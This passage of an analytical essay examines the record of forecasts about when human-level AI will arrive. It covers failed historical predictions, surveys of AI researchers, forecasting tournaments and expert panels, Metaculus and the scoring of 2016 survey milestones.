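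People who volunteer a prediction tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts estimates the difference between similar groups at roughly a decade. A collection of public statements therefore makes the field look more optimistic than it was and its forecasting record look worse.

### What the false alarms prove

Someone who had predicted every year since 1956 that human-level AI would arrive within twenty years would now have fifty failed predictions, those made from 1956 to 2005, and no successes. He would have the same record today whether human-level AI arrives in 2035, which would make his predictions from 2015 onward correct, or in 2200. No prediction of this kind can succeed before human-level AI arrives, so all those settled so far have to be failures.

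The failed predictions therefore have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 between arrival in 2035 and arrival in 2200. The ratio might differ slightly from 1 because the difficulty of the problem could have affected how many people made early predictions. If AI is so hard that it will take until 2200, the first programs might have looked less promising. Suppose a wave of early optimism was 90% likely if the true date is 2035 and 80% likely if it is 2200. The failed predictions would then favour 2035 very slightly, with a ratio of about 1.1.

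The record does rule out arrival in 1980 or 2000, but this is the same fact as the seventy years without success, which Laplace's rule and Davidson's method already take into account. A forecaster who lowers her probability because of those seventy years, then lowers it again because so many predictions failed, counts the same evidence twice.

The failed predictions are much better evidence about the forecasters than about when human-level AI will arrive. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years. Both ranges have passed, and both were far too narrow given what he could have known. John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years, which could still prove correct.

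The natural correction is to widen the range. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk on his findings, Armstrong (2012) urged people to be less certain. A listener asked whether he meant that AI would come later than most people thought. He said that uncertainty should grow in both directions, since someone might have a crucial insight tomorrow, and gave his own 80% interval as roughly 5 to 100 years. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive within ten years should take the record as a reason to be less confident, and so should someone who is 99% sure that it won't.

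The list of failed predictions cannot show that forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early, so it doesn't justify adding years to their forecasts. Predictions that are too late don't appear on the list. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, everyone who said 2100 will have been wrong by more than Simon was, but until then they look prudent. Finding out which way forecasters tend to err requires looking at milestones that AI has already reached. Simon was thirty years too early about chess, which was a fair reason to discount his other dates.

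Failed predictions can also discredit the method behind them, and anyone who uses that method again has to explain what has changed. The first computer to beat a world chess champion could not master everything else, which discredited the idea that mastering chess would be enough. By Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's speed, supercomputers had matched it by the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow. This largely discredited the simple form of the hardware argument, in which human-level AI arrives when computers reach that speed.

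Armstrong and Sotala explain the trouble by separating grind from insight. People can often predict how long a task will take if it needs only enough work and money, as improving computer chips has, but they can't predict when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, because they thought nobody could predict when it would be solved. A forecast based on hardware alone is sound only if human-level AI needs no new ideas, which many of the forecasters in the collection never argued.

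Cotra's report partly answers this objection, because she estimated the cost of training a system rather than the speed of a brain, and gave reasons to think known methods might be enough. Simon had no systems like today's to extrapolate from, so a company leader who extrapolates from what AI can do now is making a different argument. Simon's failure is a reason to distrust insiders' confidence, but it doesn't test the newer method.

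## Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can question a whole field, including researchers who would never have volunteered a date and so would be missing from a collection of public predictions. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known series, with surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. She also ran one in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 still listed its results as "coming soon", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The 2023 answers are now three years old. More recent opinions come from smaller groups, such as the monthly panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

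### Whom Grace asked, and what

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey, which was sent to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covered the next two surveys. The 2023 survey added researchers from four more conferences and journals and went to about 20,000 people.

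Most respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the rest were asked the same about every occupation. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption, and set a higher bar than human-level AI because they include physical work such as surgery. In an earlier survey, carried out in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked only about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. Their respondents thought this 50% likely by 2040 to 2050.

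| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Every task: 10% likely by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task: 50% likely by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation: 50% likely by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three points on a timeline, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points. For each future year, they then averaged the curves' probabilities of arrival by that year. The combined median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

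A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot fit all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some of the curves were barely affected by a person's 10% or 90% answer. When he used curves that fit every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

### Every task, or every occupation

In all three surveys, the median forecast date for automating every occupation was more than sixty years later than the median for every task. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. These forecasts are inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

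Even more oddly, respondents in 2016 expected machines to surpass people at every task within 45 years, but thought automating the single occupation of AI researcher would take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

Each person received one of the two questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs, and the gap must come mainly from the questions. Before estimating a date for the automation of every occupation, people had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This probably drew their attention to the hardest cases. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know which of these differences matters.

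They also estimated timelines less directly, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it and extrapolating from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years in the direct forecasts for every task and 93 for every occupation.

The gap is large enough to change what the survey implies about short-range predictions. Adamczewski lists the answers of respondents who were asked for probabilities within ten years of 2023. For machines surpassing people at every task, the mean answer was 18% and the median 10%. For full automation of every occupation, the mean was 6% and the median 0%. Someone could therefore truthfully report either that the typical researcher sees no chance of full automation by 2033, or that researchers on average see nearly a one-in-five chance of machines surpassing people at every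 task by then.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. All seven gave the earlier date, for tasks, and only one also gave the later date, for occupations. He recommends pooling the two sets of answers, which produces a median of 2073. Pooling prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but it is a compromise between two wordings, and the survey results are not evidence that the truth lies halfway between them.

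### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two forms. Half of the respondents gave the years by which arrival would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of arrival within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups were describing how the probability of arrival rises over time, so their answers should have matched.

In 2023, the median forecast for when AI could do every task was 17 years away among people who gave years and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities. Individuals who gave years typically said that arrival was 50% likely within 20 years, while those asked for the probability of arrival within 20 years typically said 30%. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. Research on forecasting does not establish which form of question gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues average the two.

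Where respondents had studied also made a large difference. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 30 years until AI could do every task, while those with one from North America gave 74. Seniority and citation counts made no detectable difference. If knowledge of AI drove the answers, one would expect seniority and citations to matter more than place of study.

Most respondents probably had no settled view on when human-level AI would arrive. A third of those who answered in 2016 had previously given the question little or very little thought.

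### The width of the forecast, and its move in 2023

The combined 2023 forecast gives a 10% chance that AI will be able to do every task by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. For every occupation, it gives 20% by 2051 and 80% by 2843. Ord notes in his Forethought essay that the 80% intervals run from years to centuries.

Much of this width comes from disagreement among respondents. In Adamczewski's pooled version, a quarter of them gave arrival by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. With opinion this divided, the combined forecast depends heavily on how the answers are averaged. If three researchers give an early date 5%, 10% and 75%, their mean is 30% and their median is 10%. Grace and colleagues use the mean, which lets a confident minority raise the early probabilities. Using the median instead lowers the estimated probability of both early and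 very late arrival.

The surveys' graphs also show a narrow band around the combined curve. The band shows how precisely the surveys estimate the average opinion, but it is easy to misread as a sign of how much respondents agree. It was thinner in 2023 because more people had answered, although they agreed no more than before.

The median forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the second shift, because authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers. The form of the question does not explain it either, since even the people who gave probabilities in 2023 had a shorter median wait (34 years) than all respondents combined in 2022 (37 years).

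A sudden shift in forecasts can be a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but much of the evidence was available before the 2022 survey. Google described its language model PaLM in April 2022, two months before the survey opened, and showed that models were still improving as they grew. ChatGPT followed in November and made such abilities widely known. I suspect many researchers were catching up with their own field, in which case the 2060 median was never well supported. The median for automating every occupation looks even less reliable. It shifted later by 26 years between 2016 and 2022, a period of rapid progress, and then earlier by 48 years.

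But forecasts changed less in 2023 than "thirteen years" suggests, because the date by which respondents saw a 10% chance that AI could do every task moved only from 2029 to 2027. We also cannot infer from this change which way forecasts will move next, and anyone who could predict that should change their forecast now.

### The 2016 milestones after ten years

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, many of which can now be scored. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in under a year. The combined median forecasts put 20 of the 32 within ten years, or by mid-2026.

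Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 had happened by February 2023, whereas the respondents' answers implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. The score worsened to about 0.27 when all their dates were made 1.5 times more distant, and to about 0.29 when they were made 1.5 times closer.

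That supports their sense of the overall pace, but not much else. A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen, and so gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

Scott Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts more favorably in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk. He concluded that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right", predicting six milestones too early and six too late. His best example was a good high-school history essay, which they had expected AI to write in 2023. But he used only the answers of people who gave years. Including those who gave probabilities moves the median for the essay to 2026, so even this verdict depends on how the question was asked.

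The table compares both medians with the dates on which the milestones were reached. Those up to 2023 are Alexander's.

| Milestone | Median, people who gave years | Median, everyone | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
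| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2028 | 2021 |
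| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2059 | arguably 2026 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | 2022 | not by mid-2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2021 | 2022 | not by mid-2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | 2023 | not by mid-2023 |

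In 2021, AI also learned to sort unfamiliar objects into classes, roughly on time. The four late milestones all involve games or robots, while most of the early ones involve language, programming or mathematics. The AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence described this pattern in 2023, and results in mathematics have since made it much stronger.

Seven more milestones had forecast dates between 2024 and 2026: translating as well as a fluent amateur, handling telephone banking, assembling any Lego set, beating professional testers at all Atari games, reading aloud like a voice actor, recognising an object after seeing one picture of it, and learning to translate speech from subtitled films. Levermore and Alexander marked all seven as unmet in 2023. Amateur-level translation has very probably been achieved since, but there is no agreement on whether the other six have been met.

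The combined median dates for the remaining eight have not yet passed. These milestones are producing a song good enough for the American Top 40, producing a song that could pass for a particular artist's, winning a 5-kilometre race on two legs, playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, deciphering an unknown language, mastering Go from no more games than a person plays, and writing a best-seller.

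Judges disagree even about which milestones AI has already met. The post *atari early* counted beating professional testers at Atari as met ahead of time, years before Levermore and Alexander marked it as unmet. Rethink Priorities, Levermore's employer, records that he changed his mind about StarCraft and about explaining moves, which worsened the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. Alexander's article counts 11 milestones as met in one table and nine in another.

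His verdict still looks reasonable as a claim about the total. People who gave years expected about 18 or 19 of the 32 milestones to be reached by mid-2026, based on interpolating between the probabilities in Levermore's table. Twelve or thirteen clearly have been, and the total would match the forecast if five or six of the doubtful ones were counted too.

The respondents' long-range dates now look too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a mathematical model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student scored 90. The respondents' median forecast for this milestone was about 25 years later, and they had given it less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI systems have also settled long-open problems in mathematics, though people can dispute whether they choose their own theorems as routinely as another milestone requires. These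 were two of only three milestones that the respondents had placed more than twenty years away. So far, forecasts that distant can only have been proved wrong by milestones arriving early, so two cases do not prove a general bias. But they do show that accuracy on five-year questions is a poor guarantee of accuracy on thirty-year questions, which most resemble the question about human-level AI.

The 2022 survey's forecasts now look better than they did when Alexander criticised them. He objected that respondents expected AI to master poker in 2027, though it had done so in 2019, and that they expected five milestones to take four to ten years, though ChatGPT reached them within months. The respondents made new mistakes about language, but they also corrected most of the 2016 survey's largest error by moving the forecast for the Putnam mathematics contest from 2051 to 2027 and for publishable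 theorems from 2066 to 2037.

### What a survey can show

These surveys are good evidence of what AI researchers think. The invitations did not mention the risks of AI, Grace's team paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and they tend to expect earlier dates, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier median. Errors of this kind are small compared with the effect of question wording, which surveying more people would not reduce.

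A survey can therefore refute claims about what researchers believe. In 2023, about 15% of those who gave probabilities put at least a 50% chance on machines surpassing people at every task within ten years, and a similar share put the chance at 0%. These results count against both the claim that no serious researcher expects such AI soon and the claim that the field agrees it is imminent.

The surveys provide limited evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Knowing how to build AI systems does not make the respondents good forecasters, and their answers vary by decades for reasons unrelated to AI. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates. The answers still deserve some weight because they shifted when AI improved, and because the 2016 respondents predicted the near-term pace of progress fairly well.

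The combined forecast for when every occupation could be automated has a median of 2116, but it also includes a 10% chance by 2037, about ten years from now. The late medians that people sometimes cite against short-range predictions therefore don't rule those predictions out. To justify a probability near zero from the survey, a reader would have to side with the half or more of respondents who saw no chance of automating every occupation within ten years, and explain why the people who answered about tasks should count for less.

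## Forecasting tournaments and panels

Surveys like Grace's pay researchers to answer, whether or not their forecasts turn out to be right. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, which gives participants a reason to look things up and be honest about their doubts. The organisers can also check later who did well. Most of the AI questions that can already be checked asked how AI would perform on tests one to three years later, and forecasters usually predicted lower scores than AI achieved.

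In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term and mostly geopolitical questions. He asked how AI would do a year later on two benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The superforecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. According to Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt's own MATH forecast was even lower. He did much better the following year, when the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts.

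### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but some other accounts reverse the two numbers. The number who answered each question matters more and was often small. For example, only five AI specialists forecast when AGI would exist.

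By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the outcomes concerned AI's abilities, and the table shows the probability each group had given to each.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
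| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four tests, the superforecasters by more. Benjamin Todd, who compared a wider range of forecasts in October 2026, also found that superforecasters gave later dates than AI experts. But the four underestimates are closer to one surprise than to four, because a model that reasons better will do better on all of these tests.

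The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Specialists may simply be more optimistic about their own subjects, and the experts' greater accuracy on AI may have been luck.

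Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat a rule that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the rule either. The institute explains that simple rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Dating human-level AI by continuing a trend requires choosing which trend leads to it, and the tournament did not test that choice.

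The results also cannot show whose long-range views to trust. Participants who did well on the short-run questions held much the same range of views about risks up to 2100 as those who did badly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of paid discussion between the two sides barely changed either side's views.

### The tournament's dates for advanced AI

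Organisers cannot wait until 2060 to pay people for a forecast about 2060, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. This method rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It encourages effort, but if the whole group makes the same mistake, it rewards participants for making that mistake too.

One question was when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it as an AI, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a median of 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI specialists who answered gave a median of 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100.

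Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and about 21% by 2050, while the five AI specialists gave 9% and 46%. In an unpaid questionnaire after the tournament, the superforecasters put only a 13% chance on AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. These forecasts could be consistent if Bostrom's standard is much lower, but other answers are harder to reconcile. The superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3% for the period before 2100 but 3.8% for the period before 2070, even though any such year before 2070 is also before 2100. Skill at short-range forecasting evidently does not give people settled views about the distant future.

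The experts were not typical of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI.

### The AI Digest survey

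The next exercise drew people who already expected rapid progress. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking its readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 people answered. About three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

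Epoch AI scored the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and about a third did. The last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
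| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
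| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Two of the starting scores jumped while the survey was open because OpenAI announced a new model, o3. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upward from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the share of intervals for that row may be based on the older figure.

The respondents forecast the benchmarks well. Their median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and of the other three, one was too high and two were too low. Some of the accuracy was luck, since the median for FrontierMath was well below the eventual result before o3 and somewhat above it afterwards. The respondents did worse on AI's wider effects and risks. They overestimated public concern and underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk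 that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

### Why an honest wide interval scores better

A scoring rule for intervals has to reward precision without encouraging forecasters to overstate it. One common rule scores an 80% interval by adding its width to ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two forecasters both consider $16 billion a reasonable guess on the revenue question. One gives an interval of $14 to 18 billion. The other, who admits to knowing little about the finances of AI companies, gives $8 to 40 billion, which includes the actual result of $30.4 billion.

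| | Width | Distance outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 to 18 billion | 4 | 12.4 | 4 + 10 × 12.4 = 128 |
| $8 to 40 billion | 32 | 0 | 32 |

If revenue had been $16 billion, the narrow interval would have had the better score, 4 against 32. If these were the only two possible results, the narrow interval would be the better choice only for someone more than 77% sure of the $16 billion result.

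Because misses are multiplied by ten, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the top of the interval by $1 billion always adds one penalty point, but removes ten if revenue turns out higher still. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of higher revenue is above 10%. The same holds at the bottom, so the best interval leaves out exactly 10% of the probability on each side. An interval of $0 to 1,000 billion would always contain the answer but would score 1,000, which is very poor.

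Applied to dates, the rule imposes a ten-point penalty for every year by which the actual date falls outside the interval, whether before or after it. A forecaster who is confident that human-level AI will arrive in the 2060s therefore takes the same kind of risk as one who is confident it will arrive in 2028.

People often give intervals that are too narrow, and sometimes this is visible before anyone knows the answers. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what percentage of human entrants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, and respondents were free to answer "0 to 100". Carlini (2025) found the answers so narrow and scattered that no possible result lay inside more than half of them. At most half of the respondents could therefore be right, although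 each had claimed to be 90% sure.

He saw overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who expected language models to come to nothing. Some of the low answers were already out of date, with upper limits below what AI could probably do at the time. AI Digest's respondents did much better, perhaps because they forecast only one year ahead and because the people who chose to give intervals were comfortable with them.

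### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that surveying the same people repeatedly helps to separate real changes of mind from noise.

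Several of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with events.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 | 75% by 2030 | 97.6% on the harder tier 4 in 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
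| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% likely by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The third row comes from the evaluation group METR, which measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. When the panel began answering in April 2026, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours, so in under three weeks AI made most of the progress that the experts expected for the year.

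The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in a computer-checked proof of about 17 million lines. The experts had made their forecasts about 14 months earlier.

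An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this alone does not make the forecast a bad one. The panelists' reasons, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises, are more revealing. Some based low forecasts on the prize's rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication, so they may not have had a low opinion of AI. Others argued that such problems need deep new concepts, which current kinds of AI could not supply, or noted that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. The arguments about AI's abilities have held up poorly. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, so a large minority were much closer than the median.

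As in Grace's surveys, the exact question matters. In mid-2026, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). That question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Alpöge's proof may not count, because he guided Claude's search.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AGI. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts thought it 25% likely by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

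People who quote "2050" tend to leave out the "if so" that makes it a conditional date. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two sets of answers. The chance of arrival within ten years is then somewhat below 20%, which makes early arrival unlikely in the experts' view but is far from the near-zero chance needed to reject it.

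The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. In 2022, on a different definition, superforecasters had given a date 14 years later than AI specialists did. The superforecasters also raised their ratings of AI's importance by 2040 more than the experts did. On a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8, their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The panel has since considered AI's dangers and then its benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast of a ten-year rise in life expectancy under rapid progress.

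LEAP's widely quoted 23% figure is the experts' forecast of the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" as the closest description of AI progress in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. The institute first reported the figure as a 23% chance of that scenario by 2030, but later corrected its wording. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* explained the difference with an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of victory.

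Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in the panel's combined forecast to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. They warn that averaging the experts' distributions can produce a badly calibrated forecast even when each distribution is well calibrated. When this happens, the average is usually too wide, so some of the width of a combined timeline may come from the averaging itself.

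### Metaculus: from fifty years to six

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which continuously updates a combined forecast. Its best-known AGI question sets four conditions, including general robotic abilities. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the question's median forecast fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about six years away (2031) by December 2024. A later version of the review reports that by February 2026 the median had moved later, to 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029.

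The release of ChatGPT cannot explain most of that shift toward earlier dates. Hadshar gives the median at the end of October 2022, a month before the release, as 2040. By then the median had already moved about thirty years closer, and it moved only nine more years over the next two years. New forecasters also kept joining, so part of the shift may reflect who was answering.

A median fifty years away was not a good reason to dismiss arrival within the next decade. A forecaster who held the 2020 median would have given about a 16% chance of arrival by 2031 under the widest of the lognormal spreads considered earlier, and about 0.1% under the narrowest. A forecast with the narrowest spread could hardly have accommodated the evidence that followed.

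Metaculus has a weaker record on AI than on other subjects. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports an average logarithmic score of 0.70 on that tournament's questions, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions about quantities. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole permitted range would score zero. About 70% of the AI forecasts scored above zero. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, which they thought would drive AI progress.

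### From benchmarks to dates

Fast progress on benchmarks is only weak evidence for early human-level AI, because people who expect late dates often predict fast progress too. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. The rest were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Epoch AI traces much of the disagreement to what the benchmarks measure. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median of about 2031 for AGI, while Ege Erdil expects progress to take decades. A crucial difference between them is how well they think a high score predicts performance on real work. RE-Bench is supposed to track AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas a research team handles many tasks at once in millions of lines of code, so a system could master the benchmark and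 still be unable to do the team's work.

Forecasters sometimes expect AI to reach a milestone but doubt its significance. LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to beat their own group's score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of them thought such a win would mean little, because the benchmark includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, and tests so many AI systems that one might win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this reading, but the objections are sensible.

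The likelihood ratio shows roughly how much a surprising benchmark score should change a forecast. Suppose AI had an 80% chance of beating the forecasts on some benchmark if human-level AI is less than ten years away, and a 60% chance if it is further away. The ratio is then 1.33, which would raise the probability of human-level AI within ten years from 20% to 25%. Four such results would raise it to 44% if they were independent, but most benchmarks improve together, so the right figure is much nearer to 25%.

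The surprises count more against confident scepticism. Anyone who thought human-level AI was far off because machines would not do research-level mathematics for decades now needs another reason. The superforecasters' 1% for AGI by 2030 may still prove right, but it deserves less trust than their general reputation suggests, because they gave 2.3% to the Olympiad result in the same tournament.

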